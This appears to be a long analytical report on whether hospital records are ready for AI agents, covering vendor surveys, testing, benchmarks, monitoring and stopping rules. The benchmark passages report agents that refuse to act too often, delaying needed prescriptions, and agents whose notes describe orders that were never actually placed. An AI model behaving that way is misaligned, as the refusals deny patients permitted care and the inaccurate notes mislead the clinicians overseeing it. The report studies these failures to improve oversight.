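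No published study appears to compare the two approaches directly. On the available evidence, a narrow repair is a better way to start when the agent has a narrow scope, with some exceptions. Patient matching has to cover every patient, because software can't tell whether two records belong to one person without comparing them with others. The hospital should also keep a single catalog of code mappings and one format for recording changes, so that the next agent can reuse them.

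This only works if the agent's permissions are limited to the tasks and data that the repair covered. An agent that can browse the whole chart will sooner or later use entries that nobody has repaired. Before letting the lisinopril agent renew blood thinners as well, the clinic has to check a new set of data, including kidney function, bleeding history and planned operations.

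## What surveys show about data readiness

No public survey appears to have measured how many hospitals have records good enough for an AI agent. Companies have instead asked health care leaders what they think of their own organizations' data. The usual term is data readiness, which roughly means how complete, consistent, well governed and available to an AI system the data are. Each company defines it differently, and most sell products or services meant to improve it.

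### Seven surveys and their sponsors

HIMSS, an association of health technology professionals that also does market research, ran two of the main surveys. One was for *Data Readiness*, by InterSystems, a company whose software connects and cleans health records. The other was for the consultancy Guidehouse, which published the results in its *2026 Healthcare AI Trends Report* (2026).

Four more sponsors sell data platforms: Cloudera, Innovaccer, Arcadia and Snowflake. Cloudera's *The Data Readiness Index 2026* (2026) covers seven industries, and the company published the health care results separately in *The Data Readiness Index*. Innovaccer's *62% of Healthcare Leaders Say Fragmented Data Is Blocking AI Scale* (2026) and Arcadia's *New Survey* (2026) are press releases. Snowflake (2026) worked with Hakkoda, a data consultancy that IBM owns. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI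 readiness* describes research with The Health Management Academy, a membership organization for health system executives.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSystems, with HIMSS | February 2026 | 100 | US managers and executives who help choose or oversee data systems | Does exchanging data without preparing them give limited value for analytics or AI? | 86% agreed |
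| Cloudera | January to March 2026 | 1,270 in seven industries, with no figure for health care | IT leaders worldwide, at companies with more than 1,000 employees | Do you have complete visibility of where all your data are? | 87% in health care said this was very or extremely true |
| Innovaccer | Published January 2026 | 150, from 103 organizations | US health care professionals | What is the top barrier to scaling AI? | 62% cited fragmented data systems |
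| Guidehouse, with HIMSS | Summer 2025 | 50 | Executives and IT leaders at hospitals and health systems | Do you feel operationally ready to deploy AI? | 52% did |
| Arcadia | March 2026 | 281 | Leaders of providers, insurers and service companies at the HIMSS conference | What is the main challenge in scaling AI responsibly? | 31% said workflows, 27% education, 22% data foundations and 20% measuring impact |
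| Snowflake, with Hakkoda | Published March 2026 | 183 | US executives and managers at providers, insurers, nonprofits and public health agencies | Is data sharing a higher priority than it was one or two years ago? | 85% said yes |
| Microsoft, with The Health Management Academy | Published January 2026 | Not in the public summaries | Senior executives of US providers | How far have you got with AI agents? | 43% were piloting or testing them, and 3% had them in live workflows |

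Some of these questions are only loosely related to the condition of a hospital's data. A hospital might give data sharing a higher priority because its records are in poor condition or because they have become good enough to share, and Snowflake's 85% is consistent with either explanation.

Results about agents also depend on which categories a survey counts. Pennic (2026) reports in *HIMSS26* that 64.5% of Snowflake's respondents had adopted agents, were experimenting with them or planned to use them within 12 months. Microsoft's much lower figure of 3% counts only live use. That figure is slightly uncertain, since The Health Management Academy's *The Readiness Gap* puts it at about 4%.

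### The HIMSS results in detail

InterSystems' headline finding is that 86% of respondents agreed with the statement "interoperability without data preparation provides limited value for analytics or AI". Interoperability means the exchange of data between systems. Only 36% agreed strongly, while 50% agreed somewhat. The statement is hard to dispute, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. So the result mostly confirms that health care leaders know messy data are a problem, but it doesn't measure how messy their own data are.

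Respondents disagreed about what interoperability should include. For 35%, it meant moving data reliably between systems, while 36% also included cleaning, standardizing and enriching the data. Two-thirds (67%) said that most interoperability problems now concern data readiness, not connectivity.

Most respondents (73%) agreed that data preparation problems persist after a move to the cloud, and only 34% thought the move improves data quality by default. Fewer than half agreed that migration reduces inconsistencies or that it had significantly improved their own data. As Jeff Fried of InterSystems points out, migration changes only where the data are stored. In the earlier glucose example, the codes GLU and BG-7 would still need mapping in the cloud.

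But 64% agreed that cloud platforms make it easier to automate data preparation. A hospital could reasonably move to the cloud for that reason, as long as it also budgets for cleaning its data.

HIMSS also asked how organizations prepare data for analytics or AI. Respondents could name several methods and named two on average:

- 57% used custom scripts or tools built in-house
- 50% used data integration tools from another company
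- 39% had IT staff clean data by hand
- 9% used largely automated processes with minimal manual work

InterSystems concludes that most of these methods can't handle the volume of data that AI needs. That is probably true of cleaning by hand, but a custom script can run automatically every night. The 9% may therefore understate how much hospitals automate. Some manual work is also desirable, such as having an expert approve the code for a potassium test before an agent uses it.

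More encouragingly, two in three leaders in the same survey, InterSystems' *From Interoperability to AI Readiness*, were satisfied with how ready their data were for analytics, and 47% were satisfied for AI. Readiness seems to depend on how the data are used. A monthly report on diabetes care can still be useful if a few medication lists are outdated, but an agent that renews prescriptions needs each patient's list to be current.

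### How Cloudera's figures fit together

In Cloudera's health care results, 87% of respondents said they knew where all their data was, but only 13% said all of it was fully governed. Lack of access to all the necessary data had hindered projects, according to 45%. Since 87 and 45 add up to 132, at least 32% of respondents must have said both that they knew where all their data was and that lack of access had hindered their projects.

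These answers are compatible. A hospital may know that an old pharmacy system holds ten years of prescriptions but have no interface that lets an agent read them, in which case it has visibility without access. If it then builds the interface but nobody is responsible for correcting the entries, it has access without governance.

The 13% who said their data was fully governed is less alarming given that another 53% said almost all of theirs was. The combined 66% was the second-highest share among the seven industries. Cloudera doesn't define "fully governed", so a cautious respondent might have answered "almost all" because of a small gap.

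In the full report, 80% of health care respondents said it was very or extremely true that they could access all of their organization's data at any time. If 45% also had projects hindered because they couldn't, at least a quarter of respondents gave both answers, which are hard to reconcile. Some may have been thinking of past projects, or may have overstated their access when answering the general question.

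The 45% is also far below the 79% for all industries combined. Health care may have fewer problems, which would be surprising, or Cloudera may have counted different answers in the two reports. Its handling of another question, about whether slow or unreliable infrastructure hinders operations, suggests the second explanation. Cloudera's full report says that infrastructure "always" hinders 28% of health care respondents. The health care report says that it "had hindered" them, and Cloudera's *Healthcare organizations continue to face governance and data challenges* (2026) says that it "consistently hinders" them. The seven industries' figures average 32%, the same as the overall share who answered "often", so the 28% is probably the share of health care respondents who answered "often". If Cloudera treated the question about access in the same way, the 45% would leave out organizations with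 only occasional trouble.

### Margins of error

If each sponsor had picked its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of people asked. For 86% of 100 people, this is 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14/100), or about 7 percentage points.

| Result | People asked | Margin of error | Plausible range |
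|---|---|---|---|
| 86% say exchange without preparation has limited value | 100 | 7 points | 79% to 93% |
| 73% say problems persist in the cloud | 100 | 9 points | 64% to 82% |
| 62% cite fragmented data | 150 | 8 points | 54% to 70% |
| 52% feel operationally ready | 50 | 14 points | 38% to 66% |
| 22% cite data foundations | 281 | 5 points | 17% to 27% |
| 85% give data sharing a higher priority | 183 | 5 points | 80% to 90% |

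In the survey, 9% of organizations had largely automated data preparation. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 5% to 16%, calculated with a method that works better for small percentages than the simple formula.

The range for operational readiness is too wide to show whether most hospitals feel ready. Guidehouse nonetheless announced the result under the headline *Survey: Nearly 50% of hospitals aren’t ready to implement AI at scale* (2026). The "nearly 50%" is 24 people, who were answering for their organizations, many of which were systems with several hospitals. If two of the 26 who felt ready had answered differently, the headline could have been "most hospitals aren't ready". Guidehouse would have needed about 1,070 randomly chosen respondents for a margin of error of 3 points.

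Innovaccer's margin of error is probably wider than the table shows because its 150 respondents came from 103 organizations, and colleagues who use the same software are likely to give similar answers. If colleagues always agreed, the survey would effectively have 103 respondents and a margin of about 9 points.

Decimal places can also make a small survey look more precise than it is. Pennic reports that 59.56% of Snowflake's respondents chose administrative workflows as a use for agents. That is 109 of 183 people, so "about 60%" would be just as informative.

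### Who answers and who pays

None of the seven sponsors describes a random sample. Arcadia polled people at a technology conference, and Guidehouse surveyed HIMSS members. People who attend such events or answer such surveys are probably more interested in AI than the average hospital manager.

Differences in who chooses to answer a survey can distort its result by more than the margin of error. If 40% of hospitals are ready for AI, and their leaders are twice as likely to answer as other leaders, about 57% of the answers would come from ready hospitals. Polling more people in the same way would not correct this.

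Respondents also rate their own employers, and often their own work. In Cloudera's survey of IT leaders, 68% of those in health care said the chief information officer or chief technology officer was responsible for data readiness. Rating their own work could lead IT leaders to score it too highly. But an IT leader who wants a bigger budget has a reason to describe the data as worse than it is. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

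The sponsors' interests show most clearly in their advice. Fried recommends a single platform for all the functions that InterSystems asked about, from moving data to checking their quality. Innovaccer presents 2026 as a choice between a unified platform and a growing number of disconnected tools. Guidehouse recommends outside expertise, which it sells. Any of this may be good advice, but an executive's complaint about fragmented data doesn't show that a particular product will fix the fragmentation. The same problem affects Imprivata's survey of unapproved AI tools.

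InterSystems sensibly kept its name from the respondents, so they had no reason to please it. However, HIMSS selected people involved in choosing or overseeing data systems, who are also InterSystems' potential customers. A sponsor can also influence a result by choosing the questions and headlines. Cloudera stresses "significant barriers" in its press release, yet 86% of its health care respondents were very confident that their infrastructure could support their plans for the next two to three years.

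### What "ready" means

Sources define readiness differently. Cloudera defines data readiness as the ability to govern, access, integrate and trust data across all environments. InterSystems uses the term for data that has been cleaned, standardized and delivered in a usable form. Guidehouse's operational readiness also depends on processes and staff training. The Health Management Academy includes clear accountability and continuous monitoring of agents. Rural Health Information Center's *Healthcare Readiness Report* (2026) describes a global survey in which nearly two-thirds of health care leaders said their IT was not ready to manage future risk.

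A hospital's data could be ready under one definition but not another. At the clinic with the outdated lisinopril dose, staff know where the medication list is, the agent can open it, and the entry has the right code and unit. A manager could honestly describe the data as accessible and standardized even though the dose is wrong.

A single rating for a whole organization also hides differences between tasks. Julie Smith of InterSystems notes that an emergency department treating a heart attack needs data immediately, while a researcher studying past flu rates doesn't. The accuracy needed also depends on the task, so a hospital that rates its data as "mostly ready" still has to check whether its potassium results are accurate enough for the agent that will use them.

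### Is data the main barrier?

Surveys disagree on whether fragmented data is the main obstacle to using AI at scale. Innovaccer's result suggests it is, but Arcadia's respondents ranked data foundations third of four obstacles. In Guidehouse's survey, 42% cited the quality, standardization, availability or governance of data, while 48% cited cybersecurity and privacy and 48% cited budgets or competing priorities. In Cloudera's survey, the most common reason AI projects in health care had earned less than expected was weak integration into workflows (20%). Across all industries, the most common reason was data quality (22%).

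Differences in the questions explain part of this. Arcadia's four shares add up to 100%, so each person apparently picked one challenge. Guidehouse's top four add up to 174%, so people could pick several. Innovaccer's press release doesn't give its question format. If respondents could choose several barriers, the 62% would mean that fragmented data was the most common complaint, but many who chose it might have considered another barrier more important.

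The rankings are also less certain than they look. In Guidehouse's survey, the gap between 48% and 42% amounts to three people. In Arcadia's, workflows lead data foundations by 9 points, barely more than the sampling error of about 8 points for that comparison.

Data problems seem to be one of several common barriers. Arcadia also has a commercial interest in emphasizing workflows, since it sells tools that put AI into them. Better data alone would not give a hospital enough staff to handle the cases an agent escalates, or give a doctor enough time to check its drafts.

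### What independent measures show

The best independent check is the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, which also supplies the federal figures on AI adoption. More than 2,500 hospitals took part in 2025, a response rate of 50% to 60%. *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) tracks how many hospitals send outside records, receive them, find them by searching, and integrate them into their own EHR.

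| Share of non-federal acute care hospitals that | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send records electronically | 78% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive them | 56% | 87% | 93% |
| Find them | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate them | 40% | 78% | 79% |
| Do all four | 23% | 70% | 76% |

These figures support part of what the vendors say. Hospitals got better at sending, receiving and finding records after 2023, but the share that integrated them has barely changed since 2022.

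The table also makes exchange look more routine than it is. Health IT Answers' *Raising the Bar on Interoperability* explains that the federal definition includes hospitals that do these things only "sometimes". According to HIT Consultant, 70% of hospitals did all four at least sometimes in 2023, but only 43% did so routinely, up from 28% in 2018. Irregular exchange is a serious weakness for an agent, which can't tell whether a missing record doesn't exist or just didn't arrive.

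The same hospital survey shows that barriers to exchanging data became less severe between 2023 and 2025 but remained common. Patel and colleagues list seven barriers, including mismatched formats, difficulty matching patients and the need for custom interfaces. For all seven, the share of hospitals that called the barrier "major" fell, in one case from 41% to 25%, and the share that called it "minor" rose, to between 47% and 62%.

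Clinics outside hospitals seem to be worse off. In a 2024 federal survey of more than 21,000 mental health and addiction treatment facilities, over half had to type in information they had received electronically, and about a third couldn't search for a client's outside records. The survey's size and 90% response rate make it much stronger evidence than a poll of 50 executives.

Family physicians report similar trouble. Among those satisfied with how their EHR obtains outside records, 30% still said getting them took substantial effort, compared with 55% of those who were dissatisfied. Physicians had to answer the survey to keep their certification, so the responses did not come only from those with strong opinions.

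All of these independent surveys still rely on people's reports about their own organizations. Hospitals may also have a reason to overstate their progress, because federal payment programs reward data exchange. Measuring data quality directly would require comparing records with the facts, for example by asking patients which medicines they take. Small studies have done this, including in a Spanish emergency department and a Dutch transplant clinic, and found many errors. No national audit of this kind appears to exist in the United States or other countries.

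In the 2025 NHS self-assessment, the closest non-US comparison, fewer than a third of English providers had fully integrated data flows. That is far below the American figure for integration, though the English standard is stricter. Cloudera surveyed people worldwide but did not publish health care results by region.

### Findings that recur and findings that don't

The most consistent finding is that few organizations use AI at full scale. Innovaccer puts the share at 8%, and Arcadia found that 14% had fully integrated AI's output into decisions. Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026) describes a survey of more than 60 technology leaders in which only 4% of health systems had scaled AI with measurable results. Microsoft's figure for live agents is similar, at 3%. These surveys measured different things, but all of them would have to be far off for use at scale to be widespread.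 Microsoft's figure is about a year old, though, and agents have improved quickly since.

Survey respondents also complain of scattered data, regardless of who paid for the survey. *Most health systems lack tools for vendor-agnostic interoperability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 47% of respondents in another survey had the data they needed, but in disconnected systems. Only 27% of Cloudera's health care respondents said that silos kept teams from using data effectively. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but the federal figures leave little doubt that it exists.

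Several of the most quotable numbers rest on one survey each:

- **9% prepare data by largely automated means.** Only HIMSS asked this, and some of the custom scripts it counted separately may also be automated.
- **73% still have data problems in the cloud.** This also comes only from HIMSS, but it makes sense, because moving a wrong dose to another computer doesn't correct it.
- **13% govern all of their data.** Only Cloudera asked, and "fully governed" could mean different things to different respondents.
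- **62% call fragmented data the top barrier.** Only Innovaccer found this, and the surveys by Arcadia and Guidehouse point to other barriers at least as often.
- **52% feel operationally ready.** This comes from 50 people in the summer of 2025, so it says very little about hospitals at the end of 2026.

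## Testing agents before release and monitoring them afterwards

A hospital can find out whether its own records are good enough for an agent through local testing, but not from surveys. Testing in stages makes sense because the early stages put no patient at risk and the later ones reveal problems that can't be found earlier.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
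|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Runs the agent on old requests | Wrong answers, including on rare cases that staff pick out | What patients would have said if the agent had asked |
| Copy of the record system | Lets the agent read and write in a duplicate EHR | Wrong writes, failed tool calls, permissions that are too broad | Delays and gaps in live data from outside |
| Silent running | Runs the agent on today's cases without showing staff its output | Trouble with live data, speed and volume | How staff and patients would react |
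| Small supervised release | Lets a few staff use the agent and check every action | How people use it and which mistakes they catch | Rare harms, and problems in other departments |
| Wider use | Adds departments and checks less | Rare harms and gradual changes | Harms that nobody looks for or reports |

Tests on past cases can easily make an agent look better than it is. If a clinic runs its lisinopril agent on 500 old renewal requests and counts agreement with the doctor as success, the agent gets credit for repeating the doctor's mistakes. The clinic also has to hide from the agent everything added to the chart after each decision. Otherwise the agent might use a cardiologist's letter that the doctor didn't have because it arrived a week later.

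Testers can introduce faults into a copy of the record system without endangering anyone. They can halve a dose in a letter from outside the hospital, file a potassium result under an unfamiliar code, or disconnect the laboratory system halfway through a task, and then see what the agent writes.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes silent running as a useful step between tests on old data and clinical use. Silent running suits a warning tool better than an agent, because staff don't act on what the agent proposes. If the agent proposes a repeat potassium test that no doctor orders, the hospital never learns what the agent would have done with the result.

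For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends silent running. Where the software directly influences what people do, the paper suggests a limited release with stopping criteria that the organization sets in advance. Utah's prescribing pilots began with a supervised release.

### Duke's record-search agent

In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account of a staged release at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Their institute at Duke built the agent, Scout, which searches one patient's record and answers questions with citations. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

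Duke ran a randomized trial from September to December 2025, gave a growing group of volunteers access to Scout, and completed a security review in April 2026. In July it opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians' accounts, requiring each user to take a short course first. A total of 2,635 people had used it for 80,465 tasks by August 6.

In the trial, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6% without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and a manual check of 187 claims found no invented content. Testers found two defects later:

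- **Wrong doses.** In April, clinicians who were evaluating a discharge summary task noticed that Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Duke instructed Scout to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate a dose.
- **Answers without evidence.** In May, testers found that a helper agent could fail partway through a search and leave Scout to answer with nothing to support it. Duke moved the check for evidence to the moment just before the answer, and added two tests that run before every new release.

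The dose error never reached a patient's chart. The trial had not ruled out such problems. It found no invented claims among 187, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%, and a wrong total of real doses might not count as an invention.

Duke also set numerical requirements for sharing saved prompts. Before a small team of up to about five people uses a prompt, it must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of them. With exactly five cases, all must pass, but a prompt that fails 45% of the time would still do that about one time in 20. The next level, for up to about 20 people, requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and even 30 perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. These requirements may be adequate for software that only reads records and cites its sources, but they would be far too weak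 for an agent that sends prescriptions. Of 752 saved prompts, only two had completed approval for use across the health system.

### What benchmarks measure

A hospital can narrow its choice of agents with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring. MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025, contains 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated EHR with 100 patients. The best model at the time completed 69.67% of them, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. By July 2026, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 94.0% for the health care model of that name, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.4% for GPT-5.5.

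These scores are weak evidence that an agent can prescribe safely. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. The simulated EHR also confirms each change without saving it, so the benchmark tests what an agent tries to do rather than what ends up in the record.

The 2026 benchmarks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, and the scoring software checks whether the right orders exist in the simulated EHR afterwards. In May, the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt but succeeded on all three attempts for only 28%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so current agents probably do better.

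About half of the failures involved clinical reasoning, often a missing detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan. When agents failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the correct order in their note but never placed it. A doctor who read only the note would think the patient was getting the treatment.

More recent models also leave steps out. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 31 models questioned simulated patients, ordered tests and recorded a diagnosis in 333 cases. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 87.4% and 24.3%. The scoring is strict, since a typical case has four compulsory questions and five compulsory uses of tools, and a model fails if it misses any of them. The percentages do not distinguish omissions that would matter to the patient from those that would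 not.

### How a high average can hide harmful actions

A task completion rate doesn't measure how serious an agent's errors are. Two agents could each complete 98% of their tasks, even if one occasionally books the wrong appointment and the other occasionally doubles the dose of a blood thinner.

Average performance can improve even as safety declines. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which their tools malfunctioned, with and without a set of added checks. With the checks, a model called Ministral succeeded more often overall, but its unsafe results rose from 172 to 307 out of 504 in cases that required an action. On a different set of tasks, the checks reduced the unsafe results of another model, Qwen3.5, from 12 to none, but its successes also fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Refusing to act avoids some errors, but the delay may harm a patient who needs a prescription.

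Rare failures may also cluster in one kind of case. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that talk to patients. Between 56% and 99% of responses passed on clinical safety, depending on the agent, and the best agents' few failures were almost all of a single type. An agent that fails 1% of the time in testing could therefore fail much more often at a clinic where that type of case is common.

Some newer benchmarks score an agent's investigation separately from its answer. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 agents on decisions about patient records, and the best was right 76.1% of the time. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when a correct answer counted only if the investigation behind it was sound. All 16 also gave definite answers too often when the question could not be answered from the record, which is the danger in the example with three doses of rivaroxaban.

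*MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) combines 342 tasks from three earlier benchmarks and scores seven aspects of how an agent works. A single critical violation, such as breaching a patient's privacy, reduces the agent's conduct score to zero. Tang and Wang also added health-specific checks, error recovery and permissions to the software around the model, which improved success within three attempts in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and test environment. A hospital therefore needs to test the whole product it will use, since a score for the underlying model could overstate or understate the product's performance.

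*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that benchmarks often predict performance in use poorly because they rarely include the unclear questions and long exchanges that make real work difficult. Benchmarks are most useful for rejecting weak products before local testing.

### CHAI's framework: judging the plan and the result

An agent can get the right result through a flawed process. For example, it might renew lisinopril at the correct dose without looking at the potassium result, which happens to be normal. A test that checked only the prescription would pass the agent.

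CHAI therefore recommends comparing the steps an agent proposes with expert judgment or a set of acceptable plans. For example, the renewal agent could read the potassium result before or after the blood pressure, as long as it reads both before drafting the order.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* also includes a measure that counts a task as complete only if the agent broke no rules while doing it. If an agent completes 95 of 100 tasks but opens a psychiatric note it doesn't need in ten of those 95, it scores 85%.

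A hospital can turn CHAI's question about supervising staff into safety measures. Take a nurse who has just begun handling renewals:

| What a supervisor would do | What to measure for the agent |
|---|---|
| Read all of the nurse's early renewals, then some at random | Share of wrong actions in a random sample |
| See whether the nurse asks for help at the right time | Missed and unnecessary escalations |
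| Expect the nurse to chase a test result that never arrived | Omissions |
| Ask where a dose came from | Share of doses that staff can trace to a current prescription |

An agent that can't open a patient's allergy list might report that the patient has no allergies, a mistake a nurse is unlikely to make. It might also repeat the error for hundreds of patients in one morning. Testers should therefore make searches fail on purpose and check that the agent stops.

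The framework gives hospitals measures but few passing thresholds. CHAI describes its published values as reference points to adjust for each setting, and it rejects several proposed thresholds because the cited research doesn't support them. It also marks 32 gaps in one version of its grid of measures. That version has no measures for how agents access and interpret health data or how they hand information over, which are the steps where an outdated medication list causes harm.

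### What to monitor after release

After release, a hospital needs to track several rates, and most of them are easy to misread.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Share of proposals that staff reject or change | It falls when the agent improves, but also when staff stop reading |
| Missed escalations | Check a random sample of cases the agent finished alone | Looking only at escalated cases will find none |
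| Wrong writes | Compare a random sample of entries with their sources | Counting corrections misses errors that nobody noticed |
| Complaints | Reports from patients, pharmacists and staff per 1,000 actions | Patients may not know that an agent was involved |
| Omissions | Look for calls, tests and messages that should have happened | An action that never happened may leave no log entry |

Overrides are the hardest measure to interpret, because a drop can mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have become less careful. To help tell these apart, CHAI suggests measuring how often staff accept errors that testers have planted. In live care, the software must stop any planted error that a reviewer approves from reaching the patient.

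CHAI also divides escalations into those that policy requires, those that reflect reasonable caution, and rescues after the agent failed at something it should have managed, and it counts only the rescues against the agent.

Each rate should also be broken down by language, age and department, because an agent that works well overall may do badly with some groups, such as callers who speak little English.

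### Detecting a change after an update

Since a supplier can update its model at any time, the hospital should require notice of updates in its contract and rerun a fixed set of test cases before accepting each update. It should run each case several times, because a fall of three percentage points in the success rate may be chance. CHAI cites research in which the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs.

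The total can hide a problem here too. Suppose the old version gets 470 of 500 cases right and the new one gets 475. The new version may have corrected 25 of the old errors and made 20 new ones. Someone has to read those 20 cases, and if one is a missed emergency, the hospital should probably keep the old version.

A hospital also needs to test its own changes to an agent. Between May and July 2026, Duke limited Scout to searching two years of a patient's history instead of all of it. Searches of the entire history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searches of the last 30 days. An agent with a two-year limit could miss an old allergic reaction, and the study did not test whether the change affected Scout's answers. Duke logs every use of a saved prompt with its response and citations, so it can recheck old answers and find the affected users when a defect appears.

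A tool can also become less reliable because a hospital's patients change. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning tool in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the tool was producing false alerts. Rerunning old test cases would not have revealed this problem, so hospitals also have to monitor how tools perform on current patients.

### A stopping rule with numbers

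Suppose the renewal agent handles 1,000 requests a week and staff check a random 200 of them. The clinic considers an error rate of 1% acceptable for minor mistakes, such as a 90-day supply where the rule allows 30. It might stop the agent if either of these happens:

- Staff confirm a single prescription for the wrong patient, a single renewal of a forbidden drug, or a single missed emergency.
- Staff find six or more errors of any kind in the week's 200 checks.

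If the true error rate is 1%, the second condition will stop the agent by chance in about 1.6% of weeks, or a little less than once a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule has a 56% chance of stopping the agent in any given week. At 5%, the chance is 94%. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

The 1% is arbitrary unless the clinic knows how often its staff made the same mistakes before it began using the agent. It should measure that rate during silent running, if not earlier. The checks also take a lot of time. At three minutes each, 200 checks a week take ten hours.

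At 50,000 renewals a year, even a very safe agent will probably trigger the first condition eventually. The clinic should therefore investigate each time the agent is stopped, and might restart it after finding the cause and rerunning the tests.

### Who can stop the agent, and what happens next

Any clinician on duty should be able to pause the agent without asking permission, because a pause usually does little harm and a patient could receive a wrong dose before a committee meets. Restarting the agent should require approval, such as from its named owner and a physician who understands the fault. The simplest way to pause the agent is to suspend its account, but if it shares a doctor's login, this also locks out the doctor.

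Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so staff need a list of its unfinished tasks and recent writes from the log. They may have to phone pharmacies about prescriptions already sent. They also have to take over the incoming work. At three minutes each, 200 prescription renewals a day would take ten hours of staff time. A clinic that has reassigned the nurses who used to do this work may hesitate to stop the agent when it should. The clinic can avoid this by keeping some staff in practice and running for a day without the agent every few months.

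### How many hospitals test and monitor AI

UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), published in August with the research firm KLAS, presents a survey of health system leaders. According to Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, 92% said they test AI from other companies before deployment, but only 44% said they have a dedicated environment for it, such as a copy of their live system.

The survey was small. Pennic reports a sample of 27 health systems, while Healthcare Innovation reports 25 executives. The numbers probably differ because 93% of the 27 systems, or 25, had deployed outside AI, and only those 25 answered the questions about testing. The 44% would then be 11 organizations, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points even if the sample were random. The survey also counted everything from formal test cases to limited pilots as "testing".

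Chang and colleagues reported that, in the much larger federal survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 evaluated at least some of it after deployment. A hospital that checked only one of its ten models would count, and the figure doesn't cover agents.

### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask for

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on AI in September 2025. They advise hospitals to establish policies and oversight, protect privacy, secure their data, monitor quality continually, report safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff. In 2026, CHAI published playbooks for putting such advice into practice. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, the playbooks cover topics such as assessing risk, managing outside suppliers, and overseeing AI throughout its use.

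The guidance and the playbooks are voluntary, so a hospital can ignore them and keep its accreditation. That could change if the Joint Commission turned them into accreditation standards. Many hospitals rely on the Commission's accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments, so they would have a strong reason to comply.

Confidential reporting may be the most valuable item on the list, because there are few public accounts of hospitals withdrawing agents. CHAI notes that outsiders can rarely see companies' internal safety tests. Duke published the two defects it found, but a hospital that finds a similar fault has little incentive to tell others that use the same product. The scarcity of public reports is therefore poor evidence that agents seldom fail.
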